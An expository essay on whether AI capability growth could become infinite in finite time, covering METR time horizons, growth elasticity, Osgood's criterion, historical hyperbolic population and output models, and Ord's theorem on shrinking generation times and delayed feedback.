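The mean time between failures, M, grows by 25 per cent in the first year, then by 33, 50 and 100 per cent in the next three. It follows dM/dt = 0.02M², the standard equation for singular growth with r = 2. M becomes infinite in year five, but only because the agent stops making mistakes on this type of task. The agent may be no faster than before and no better at anything else.

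Ord uses a similar example to introduce a distinction from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from his choice of coordinates. They call this a coordinate singularity. The singularity at the centre of the black hole is an essential singularity, because no change of coordinates removes it. The infinite value in year five is a coordinate singularity, since it disappears when we measure reliability as a percentage.

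The failure rate in the example falls in a straight line to zero, which is probably unusual. Fogelson and colleagues expect error rates to fall by a roughly constant proportion each year while computing power grows exponentially. If the failure rate halved every year, the mean time between failures would double every year, from 10 hours to 20, 40 and 80, and never become infinite. METR's survey of metrics describes a third option, the number of nines of reliability, which is −log₁₀(1 − p) for a task with success rate p. It is 1 at 90 per cent, 2 at 99 per cent and 3 at 99.9 per cent, and it rises in a straight line if errors fall by a constant proportion each year.

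To tell these two paths apart, we would need to measure very low failure rates, which is hard. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that finding an agent's 99 per cent horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 99 per cent of the time, would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. If 2 per cent of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect agent would score only 98 per cent, and its 99 per cent horizon would be measured as zero.

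### Time horizons

METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. The 50 per cent horizon is then a half-life, equal to about 0.69 times the mean time between failures. If the hours in the table are hours of human work, the agent's horizon grows from 6.9 hours to 34.7 hours in four years and is infinite in the fifth.

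This constant-rate model predicts that the 80 per cent horizon will be 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated horizons of 15 minutes and 59 minutes respectively, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord changed his mind about the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), where he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve and found that failure rates seemed to decline during a task for every AI model.

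That conclusion may also be too strong. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that constant failure rates can produce a curve of this shape. If an agent fails often on some tasks and rarely on others, its average success rate drops quickly at first and slowly later, even if its failure rate never changes within a task. Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models and found that the models did worse on the first steps of a task when the task was twice as long. A two-hour task therefore may not be equivalent to two one-hour tasks in a row. The link between horizons and failure rates is approximate, but in all these models of failure, the horizon goes to infinity as the failure rate goes to zero.

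The assumed shape of the success curve greatly affects the horizon at high reliability. With a constant failure rate, the 99 per cent horizon is about 1/69 of the 50 per cent horizon. With Hamilton's curve and a typical value for its shape, it is about 1/1,160, and Ord reports that METR's own curve gives a figure about twenty times larger than Hamilton's. The choice of curve has less effect on the growth rate. If the curve has the same shape for every model, all these horizons grow by the same percentage. Consistent with this, METR found almost identical doubling times of 212 days at 50 per cent success and 213 days at 80 per cent.

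Steady exponential growth in the horizon is steady linear growth on the scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmark scores, because a fortyfold rise in the horizon corresponds to roughly one unit on that scale. Chess strength and Elo are related in the same way. Many people conclude from the horizon that AI is improving exponentially. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, tells policymakers that AI's ability to solve complex software tasks "is growing at an exponential rate", which is a fair description of the horizon.

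### Can a time horizon become infinite?

METR thinks there is a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon. If a system can do any task that people can do, at an acceptable success rate, no task is too long for it. To reach an infinite horizon, growth would have to be faster than exponential at some point, because exponential growth gives a finite horizon on every date.

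*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* argues against an infinite time horizon. Long tasks are hard partly because they demand more ability and partly because they contain more steps. Greater ability deals with the first problem, but if each step carries even a tiny chance of a mistake that the agent can't undo, its success rate approaches zero as tasks get longer, so the horizon stays finite. I find this convincing against a strictly infinite horizon, though a finite one might be long enough for any practical purpose. Fox suggests that a year might be long enough if people can divide larger projects into year-long pieces.

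An agent could match human performance with a finite horizon. In METR's data, people succeeded only about half the time on tasks of around an hour and a half, so an agent with the same success rates would have a horizon of about that length. METR cautions that these people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of scale. The AI Futures model, which forecasts when AI will automate AI research, has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. If each doubling takes 0.92 times as much progress as the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 12.5 times as much as the first, so the horizon becomes infinite after a finite amount of progress. If the figure is 1 or more, the horizon stays finite. In January 2026, METR noted that changing this parameter could move the model's date for an automated coder from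 2028 to 2050.

According to Ord, an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples, and another system might solve harder problems with far less computation. He also doubts that an infinite horizon would drive an intelligence explosion, because the horizon is a duration rather than a speed.

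### Does the growth elasticity depend on the scale?

Jafari and colleagues hope to detect runaway growth with a number that doesn't depend on the choice of scale. They use the growth elasticity, which is the elasticity of dI/dt with respect to a capability measure I. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, this elasticity is r. They state that it stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the errors on each task, and they treat I as the same measure when its zero point or unit changes.

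Adding a constant to the scale changes the elasticity. Suppose dI/dt = kI, so that growth is exponential and the elasticity is 1. If we add 1 to every value and call the result J, then I = J − 1, so dJ/dt = k(J − 1) and the elasticity is J/(J − 1). This is 2 when J is 2, 1.1 when J is 11, and 1.01 when J is 101. The elasticity is above 1 at every point on this curve, so it would be a mistake to treat that as a sign of runaway growth.

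Subtracting a constant from I can hide runaway growth for a time. If dI/dt = I^1.5, the elasticity is 1.5 and I becomes infinite in finite time. With J = I − 10, the elasticity is 1.5J/(J + 10), which stays below 1 until J reaches 20. Multiplying I by a constant doesn't change the elasticity. Jafari and colleagues are right that shifting the scale doesn't affect whether I becomes infinite, but it is a mistake to assume that the elasticity is also unaffected.

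One proposed standard scale sets I to 0 at a chosen reference date. This removes the ambiguity only by picking one of many possible zeros. The choice is also awkward because the elasticity depends on the logarithm of I, which is undefined at 0. If I + 1 grows exponentially from the reference date, the elasticity of I is 0.09 when I is 0.1, 0.5 when I is 1, and 0.91 when I is 10. An earlier reference date would give a higher elasticity from the same data.

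### Anchoring the scale

A growth rate is meaningful only if the zero and unit of its scale correspond to something that matters, so the right scale depends on the purpose. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI agents. The first checks the code at fixed intervals and wants fewer errors in each interval, so the benefit stops growing at 100 per cent accuracy. The second wants the agent to handle ever longer tasks, and that benefit has no such limit. The same series of improvements in the agent can therefore bring diminishing gains to the first engineer and increasing gains to the second.

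The scale can be anchored to money. METR's survey describes a measure of how much an agent saves compared with paying a person for the same result. Suppose that spending $50 on the agent produces a result that would cost $400 from a person, spending $200 produces one that would cost $1,000, and spending $1,000 produces one that would cost $1,500. The savings are $350, $800 and $500, so the agent is worth $800 on this task if no other budget saves more. A saving of zero means the agent is no use, and a saving twice as large is worth twice as much money. The measure fails when no person could produce the result at any price.

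Time saved is closer to what matters for the speed of research, but we can't calculate it from a time horizon. METR warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An agent may need help half as often but take more human effort each time, because its failures are more complicated. To measure the time saved, researchers have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest of the work themselves.

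The amount of output can be misleading too. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Both figures are reasonable descriptions of the change, but the productivity figure is closer to what we need for an equation about research.

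A third anchor is the number of older systems that one new system replaces. If a new system does the same research as its predecessor with a third of the computation, the same computers can run three times as many copies. In Ord's notation, AI labour is L = CA, where C is computing power and A is the efficiency of the AI systems. A has a true zero, and doubling it doubles the workforce, though not necessarily the rate of discovery. Ord points out that a model built on this scale describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. The scale can't be used to measure a system that solves problems no number of older copies could solve.

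## When does self-reinforcing growth become infinite in finite time?

The simplest equation for self-reinforcing growth makes the rate of change of a capability measure A depend on a power of A itself:

dA/dt = kA^r

To solve it, we divide both sides by A^r and add up the small changes from the starting level. If A starts at 1, the solution is

A(t) = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r))

unless r is exactly 1, when it is A(t) = e^(kt). With k = 0.5 a year, three values of r give these results:

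| Year | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 32 |
| 9 | 24.8 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

In all three columns, A starts out growing at 50 per cent a year. By the time A reaches 32, its growth rate has fallen to 25 per cent if r is 0.8 and risen to 100 per cent if r is 1.2. With r = 1.2, the first doubling takes about 1.3 years and each later doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

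For any r above 1 and any starting level A₀, A becomes infinite after A₀^(1 − r) / (k(r − 1)) years. So r alone determines whether there is a singularity, but its date also depends on k and A₀. Jafari and colleagues use the same formula as an upper bound on the singularity's date. If capability always grows at least as fast as kA^r, for some r above 1, the singularity comes no later than the formula gives.

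If r is only slightly above 1, the singularity is a long way off. With r = 1.01 and the same k, it is 200 years away, but A would already be about 10^30 after 100 years. With r = 0.99 there is no singularity, yet A would be about 4 × 10^17 after 100 years. People living through that century would face much the same problem in either case.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains an earlier version of this model:

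rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effective work that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the work that each further unit of improvement takes. Hoffman explains in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* that once the system does nearly all the work on itself, its own intelligence I supplies the optimisation power. Then dI/dt is proportional to I/R(I), where R(I) is the recalcitrance at level I.

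If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and growth is linear. If it falls in proportion to 1/I, then dI/dt is proportional to I² and I becomes infinite in finite time. More generally, if recalcitrance is proportional to I^s, then dI/dt is proportional to I^r, where r = 1 − s.

Bostrom's example of falling recalcitrance was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If each doubling took the same amount of work, each added transistor took less work than the last. But the chip industry seems to have put in increasing resources, so Hoffman considers the example ambiguous.

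Two inputs that each have diminishing returns can still produce a singularity together. Suppose intelligence is proportional to software^0.6 × hardware^0.6, and the system divides its effort equally between improving software and earning money for hardware. Doubling one input raises intelligence by only 52 per cent, but doubling both raises it by 130 per cent. In Hoffman's model, the two inputs then grow together with an exponent r of 1.2.

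### The exact test

A power law is only one of many possible forms. Ord considers any equation dA/dt = f(A), in which the rate of change depends only on the current level. Climbing by a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), just as crossing a short distance takes the distance divided by the speed. Adding up these times gives the total time from A₀ to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

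Growth is singular exactly when f(A) is positive at every level from A₀ upwards and this integral is finite. Mathematicians call the condition on the integral Osgood's criterion. Positivity matters because A can't get past a level where f is zero.

A slow stretch can postpone a singularity for a very long time, but it doesn't prevent one. If f is only 0.001 a year between levels 10 and 11, A takes 1,000 years to get from 10 to 11, but the rest of the integral remains finite. If recalcitrance falls but never goes below some positive floor, growth accelerates for a while and then settles down to an exponential, which doesn't become infinite in finite time.

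Doubling times can shrink towards zero without a singularity. This happens when f(A) = A log A, a case between exponential and singular growth. With natural logarithms and a start at A = 2, the solution is A = 2^(e^t). This is about 168 after two years, 1.1 million after three, and 5 × 10^44 after five, when A doubles every two and a half days. A never becomes infinite, because going from 2^n to 2^(n+1) takes roughly 1/n years and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit.

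Squaring the logarithm is enough to change the result. With f(A) = A(log A)² and the same start, A becomes infinite in less than a year and a half. These are some of the cases Ord lists, where t* is the date of the singularity:

| f(A) | A grows roughly like | Singular? |
|---|---|---|
| constant | t | No |
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | No |
| A(log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | Yes |
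| A² | 1/(t* − t) | Yes |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | Yes |

In the last row, dA/dt = e^A. If A starts at 0, it becomes infinite after one year, but one second before then it is only about 17.

### Is A log A plausible?

The equation describes a narrow case, since any power of A above 1 gives a singularity and any power below 1 gives slower than exponential growth. Ord suggests one way it could arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from each other's work, total progress is proportional to A log A. He adds that duplicated work, or ideas getting harder to find, could easily push growth out of this narrow range.

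Kurzweil had already preferred A log A, and justified it in the same way, in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He rejected higher powers because he found it hard to see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world", as Ord quotes him. That is a good reason to expect growth to stop somewhere, but a weak one for choosing this equation, because double exponential growth would also exceed the capacity of a finite world quite soon.

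There is some historical support for equations of this type. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) describes a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee, in which the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of their levels. Its solutions are also double exponentials.

### Growth by chance

A similar test applies when growth is random. In a pure birth process, a population grows by one member at a time, and the average wait for the next birth is 1/λₙ when there are n members. Under William Feller's explosion criterion, the population becomes infinite in finite time with probability 1 if these average waits add up to a finite time, and with probability 0 otherwise.

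Suppose each member of a population produces one new member a year on average. Starting from one member, the average waits between new members are 1 year, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These add up to infinity, so the population doesn't become infinite in finite time. Now suppose each pair of members produces one new member a year on average. Starting from two members, the average waits are 1 year, 1/3, 1/6, 1/10 and so on. These add up to two years, so the population becomes infinite after two years on average. Chance affects when this happens but can't prevent it. But if the population can also shrink, it may become infinite in some runs and die out in others.

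### Why measurements can't settle the question

Osgood's integral runs to infinity, but measurements stop at the highest level reached so far. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about f, no measurements over a finite range can confirm or rule out a singularity. Suppose dA/dt were measured to be exactly A² for every A up to 1,000. If dA/dt is 1,000A above that level, growth is exponential from there on and A never becomes infinite. Conversely, growth that is exponential up to 1,000 could become singular afterwards.

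Even smooth curves with no sudden change are hard to tell apart. Between A = 22,000 and A = 485 million, A log A stays within about 6 per cent of a suitably chosen multiple of A^1.07. Only the second curve leads to a singularity, but measurements of AI progress are far too inaccurate to distinguish the two.

A rising growth rate doesn't guarantee that a measure becomes infinite in finite time either. In Ord's example, a measure grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is super-exponential but always finite.

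This limits the tests that Jafari and colleagues propose, which estimate the growth elasticity from recent data on AI systems and their resources. Their theorem requires growth to be at least kA^r at every higher level of A, and no data can show that. Ord still treats an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for a singularity and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He also recommends watching how the elasticity changes as A rises.

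### The population formula of 1960

In most animal populations, crowding slows growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that humans might be different because they can communicate and form coalitions. A larger population could then cope better with nature and grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the equation

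N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This solves a power-law equation with r of about 2.01. The population becomes infinite late in 2026. They gave the date as Friday, 13 November, presumably as a joke.

The formula fitted well, with a typical error of about 7 per cent. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have used the method to predict the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300. The formula breaks down far enough back in time. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

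The table compares the formula with estimates of the actual population. The estimates up to 1990 come from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and the later ones are based on United Nations figures.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

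For more than thirty years after publication, the forecast looked too low. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994. But the growth rate had already diverged from the formula, which implied a rise from about 1.6 per cent a year in the 1960s to 2.4 per cent in the 1980s. Actual growth fell from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent. According to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and has since halved.

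### Why population left the curve

Kremer, an economist, explained the hyperbola with two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population expands until income per person falls back to a fixed level, so technology determines how many people can live. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something. Because everyone can use an invention once it exists, technology improves faster when there are more people. If T is the level of technology and N is population, the simplest version is

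growth rate of T = gN, with N proportional to T³

where g is the research productivity of each person. The cube comes from supposing that landowners receive a third of output, which Kremer considered a generous estimate. Population then grows three times as fast as technology, so dN/dt = 3gN² and r is 2, almost exactly what von Foerster and colleagues had found.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people, and population size accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. Taken literally, the fitted line implies that population would become infinite around 2026. The ancient figures are rough, but Kremer also found that among societies that had no contact with each other, those that started with more people later had faster technological change.

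The first assumption failed because population can't adjust instantly. Once technology improved quickly enough, income per person began to rise. As families grew richer, they had fewer children, perhaps because their time became more valuable or because they invested more in each child's education. Kremer's fuller model includes this effect and predicts that population growth will eventually slow because of rising income, not the overcrowding that von Foerster and colleagues feared.

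For a more general version of the model, Kremer used modern growth rates as well as the historical pattern to estimate that dT/dt is roughly proportional to N^1.2 × T^0.4. When better technology increased population in proportion to T³, the total exponent on T was 3.6 + 0.4 = 4, far above the threshold for a singularity. With a constant population, this feedback is gone and the exponent is only 0.4, which is too low for a singularity. Whether AI systems that do research could restore the feedback depends on how their numbers and abilities respond to progress.

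### Roodman's model of world output

Economic output is a natural replacement for population, because a rich society with few children can still spend more on research. Roodman fitted a model to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. In simplified form, the model is

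dY/dt = sY^(1 + B) + δY + random shocks

Here Y is output, s measures how strongly reinvested output adds to growth, and δ is negative if the economy's productive capacity wears out over time. Output can become infinite in finite time if B is above 0. Roodman's preferred estimate of B was 0.55, which corresponds to r = 1.55. Because of the shocks and this wear, an economy that starts small may take off or decline.

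He had hoped that randomness would make an infinite outcome possible but not inevitable. But starting from output in 2019, the fitted model gave a probability of about 10^−69 that output would never become infinite. The median date for output becoming infinite was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

The model fits the broad course of history well, with most observations falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its simulated histories. It fits the industrial revolution and recent decades less well. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Since 1960, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

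The results also depend on the data used. Multiplying or dividing the oldest figures by almost three, with smaller changes to later ones, moves the median date by only a few years. But with data that began a million years ago, one version of the model gave an economy of that time a 98 per cent chance of never taking off. In the typical simulation of output per person, output became infinite by 6600 BCE.

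The forecast date has also moved later. The median was 2031 using data only up to 2000, and adding another 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years. We would expect this if world output, like population before it, was departing from hyperbolic growth. It could also be a temporary slowdown, and Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. A reader's comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* argues instead that models of early growth naturally stop working at some point.

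Roodman's better argument for taking the curve seriously comes from economic theory. Suppose output is the amount of labour and capital multiplied by the level of technology, and everything starts at 1. If investment raises every input to 2, output rises to 4. If investment then adds 4 to every input, each reaches 6 and output rises to 36. Output grows fourfold in the first round and ninefold in the second. Standard models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology or population grows at a fixed rate, whatever happens to output.

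That supports acceleration, but not a literal infinity. New ideas take time to spread, and such delays alone can keep output finite, although it might still become enormous. People would also change how much they invest as conditions changed. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, output in the simulation shot up, exhausted the resources and fell to zero.

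## What changes when each round of improvement takes time?

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, every gain in capability immediately speeds up further progress. In practice, someone has to find an improvement, build it into a new system, test it and deploy it before it can help with the next improvement. Ord compares this with the feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short to hear, and a continuous equation describes them well enough, but a step in AI development can take months or years.

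Suppose that capability grows in rounds, and that each round adds A² to A:

A → A + A²

Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in the first four rounds. It passes 3 million in the fifth and reaches about 10 trillion in the sixth. The number of digits roughly doubles each round, so growth is super-exponential. But A is finite after any number of rounds, because each round adds a finite amount to a finite number. This would be true even if each round added e^A instead of A². If a round lasts a year, A is only 2 at the end of the first year, when the continuous version, dA/dt = A², becomes infinite from the same start.

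### When the rounds add up to a singularity

Rounds can still produce a singularity if they get shorter. The generation time is the time one full round takes, from a better system to its better successor. Ord borrowed the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If Tₙ is the length of round n, his theorem states that growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

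1. The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
2. A grows without bound over the rounds.

Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date. If A stays below some limit however many rounds there are, it stays below that limit even when infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Together, the conditions are also sufficient. If both hold, all the rounds finish within a finite total time, and A passes every finite level before that time is up.

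Doing very well on one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In another, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. A grows far faster in the first example, but the rounds' durations add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. The second example has a singularity after about 100.6 years. A year before that, after some 10^200 rounds, A has risen by only about 461.

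This test has to use the generation time, not the doubling time of A. If A follows the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and each round takes a year, its average doubling time falls from 12 months in the first round to about two months in the fourth and one month in the fifth. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero, but A never becomes infinite because every round still takes a year.

### Computers that speed up their own improvement

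The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out an early model of shrinking rounds in 1985. In Ord's simplified version, AI systems do all the research needed to double the speed of computers, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The first takes two years, the next one year, then six months and so on, as in the Yudkowsky story that Chalmers quotes. Both conditions hold because speed doubles without end and the times add up to a finite total, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

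Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a more careful pair of equations:

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is annual spending on AI researchers. Both c and x start at 1. The constant 0.173 makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. If R is 1, a year's spending at the initial prices buys machines equal to the whole human community, and c becomes infinite after about four and a half years. If R is 0.1, this takes about 11 years, and if R is 0.01, a little over 21 years. Cutting spending by a factor of 100 therefore makes the time to the singularity less than five times as long.

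Solomonoff predicted growth of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years, but not a real infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since past price drops had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, asked how much that assumption could weaken before the singularity disappeared. He first supposed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, but then judged this too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Growth is only exponential if speed rises in proportion to knowledge, but there is a singularity if speed rises with the square of knowledge, perhaps because there are more computers and each is faster.

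The same difference appears when improvement comes in rounds. Suppose each generation of computers does the same amount of research to design the next, and the first takes two years. If generation n works n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 24 months, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and the total never exceeds about 3.3 years. If generation n works only n times as fast, the rounds take 24 months, 12 months, 8 months and so on. A hundred generations then take about 10 years and ten thousand take about 20, but the total has no upper limit.

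The border lies between these cases. A speed-up proportional to n log n isn't quite enough, but one proportional to n(log n)² is. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) found the corresponding border for continuous equations. It is again the A log A case, with further logarithms multiplied in.

Real research doesn't keep to such a timetable. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models ideas as arriving at random, with an average wait that shrinks as A rises. In one of the paper's illustrations, each idea doubles A, and the next wait is on average about a quarter shorter. A then becomes infinite after 19 months on average, but the date has a 90 per cent range of roughly 10 to 32 months. If each idea improves A by only 1 per cent, the range narrows to between 15.5 and 18 months, so the date is much harder to predict when progress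 comes from a few big breakthroughs than from many small ones. Even for someone who knows all the parameters and watches the process unfold, the uncertainty stays equally large as a proportion of the time remaining.

### A floor of one month

Now suppose no round can take less than a month, perhaps because training and testing a system always takes that long. Solomonoff's simplified series becomes:

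| Round | Months without a floor | Months with a floor | A at the end | Total months with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 2 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 42 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 45 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 32 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 64 | 47.5 |
| 7 | 0.375 | 1 | 128 | 48.5 |
| 17 | 0.0004 | 1 | 131,072 | 58.5 |

The two versions are identical for almost four years. At month 48, when the version without a floor becomes infinite, the version with a floor has reached only 64. From then on it doubles once a month, which is very fast but ordinary exponential growth.

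A minimum time per round rules out a singularity, but not super-exponential growth. If every round took a month and added A² to A, A would have more than 800 digits after a year. Growth that is super-exponential but not singular is a narrow special case in the continuous equations. Ord concludes that it is the normal result when a feedback loop has increasing returns and its rounds can't become arbitrarily short.

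### Continuous progress with a delay

Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal of Ord's theorem. One might still suspect that his conclusion comes from chopping progress into rounds. Li and colleagues, who cite his work, show that it doesn't. They keep progress continuous, but assume that an improvement adds to the research workforce only after a fixed delay D:

dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1 − β) · [k · A(t − D)]^λ

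In this equation, λ is how much research output rises with more parallel research effort, β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and c and k are constants. Without a delay, A becomes infinite in a finite time if λ is greater than β. Any fixed delay keeps A finite on every date.

To see why, let B = A^β. The equation then becomes dB/dt = C · B(t − D)^(λ/β), where C is another constant. If D is three months, dB/dt during the first three months depends only on values of B from before the start, so B rises by a finite amount. During the next three months, dB/dt depends only on the finite values from the first three, so B again rises by a finite amount, and the same is true of every later three-month period.

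With a three-month delay and the illustrative values λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, a system 100 times better than at the start becomes 10,000 times better about six months later, and 100 million times better about six months after that. Without the delay, the same values give a singularity in less than 17 months.

The proof requires all the feedback to be delayed. If some improvements helped research instantly, the result might not hold. I doubt that any useful improvement is instant, but a loop that takes seconds could seem instant compared with one that takes months.

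### Fast progress and self-amplification

Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* has a more general equation with a delay τ:

dx/dt = p · f(x) · e^(Φ(x(t − τ)))

Here x is the logarithmic cost measure from earlier, so a rise of 0.01 means that research tasks have become about 1 per cent cheaper. The baseline productivity of research is p, and f(x) falls as further progress gets harder. The last factor is how much AI's capability from a time τ ago boosts research.

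Suppose a laboratory finds a trick that puts x 0.01 above the path it would otherwise have followed. Its research productivity then falls by, say, 2 per cent because the easiest improvements have already been made. After the delay, its better AI raises research productivity by 3 per cent. The recursive reproduction number R is the strength of the feedback, g, divided by the rate at which progress gets harder, σ. Here g is 3 and σ is 2, so R is 1.5 and the lead grows. If the better AI raised productivity by only 1 per cent, R would be 0.5 and the lead would fade. Only gains that get through the whole development process count towards g, which excludes ideas that fail their tests or never reach the next system.

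For a small lead ξ, the equation is approximately

dξ/dt = v[g · ξ(t − τ) − σ · ξ(t)]

where v is the current speed of progress. Since v multiplies both terms, it has no effect on which is larger. A company that doubles its research budget may progress twice as fast, but in this model its R stays the same. This is why fast progress and self-amplification can each occur without the other.

The delay limits how fast a lead can amplify itself. However large v is, the lead's growth rate can't exceed ln(R)/τ. If R is 1.5 and τ is six months, each round multiplies the lead by at most 1.5, so the growth rate is at most about 0.81 a year. At that rate, the lead grows 2.25-fold a year and doubles in about ten months.

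Faster research makes the lead grow faster, up to the ceiling. If the growing difficulty of research would by itself cut productivity by 63 per cent a year at the current speed, the lead grows by about 34 per cent a year. Making progress ten times as fast raises this to 97 per cent, but with a six-month delay the growth rate cannot exceed 125 per cent at any speed. Halving the delay to three months raises the ceiling to fivefold growth a year.

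The delayed equation of Li and colleagues is the special case of this model where x is ln A, g is always λ and σ is always β. R is then λ/β, and in the long run ln A grows at exactly the ceiling rate.

Burtsev expects σ to rise as a research paradigm nears its limits, which eventually brings R back below 1. He illustrates this by placing AGI halfway to the limit of the current paradigm and ASI four fifths of the way. He sets the baseline so that AGI takes 24 years without feedback, and uses a six-month delay throughout:

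| Highest R reached | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Even feedback far too weak to amplify itself brings ASI forward by 22 years. Strong feedback shortens the gap between AGI and ASI from 72 years to less than six months. These figures aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured g or σ, and a scientific breakthrough could move the limit.

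### Which rounds can get shorter?

AI development contains many feedback loops, and Ord estimates that their generation times range from seconds to decades. The shortest loops involve scaffolds, the software around a model that directs how it uses tools and checks its work. An agent might redesign its own scaffold in seconds, so it could complete many rounds in a day. But the model inside the scaffold stays the same, and Ord expects the gains to run out quickly. This loop probably fails the second condition of his theorem.

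Chips are at the other end. AI can improve designs for existing factories, but a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades to develop. AI might shorten that greatly, but people or robots would still have to build and test the machines. For chips, the first condition looks out of reach.

Training a model falls between these extremes. Pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, takes months. Post-training then adjusts the model, often by reinforcement learning, and can improve it without starting again. Tom Davidson examined the slower process, retraining models from scratch, for the research organisation Forethought in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). At the time, training a leading model took about three months, and one to two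 years passed between major releases.

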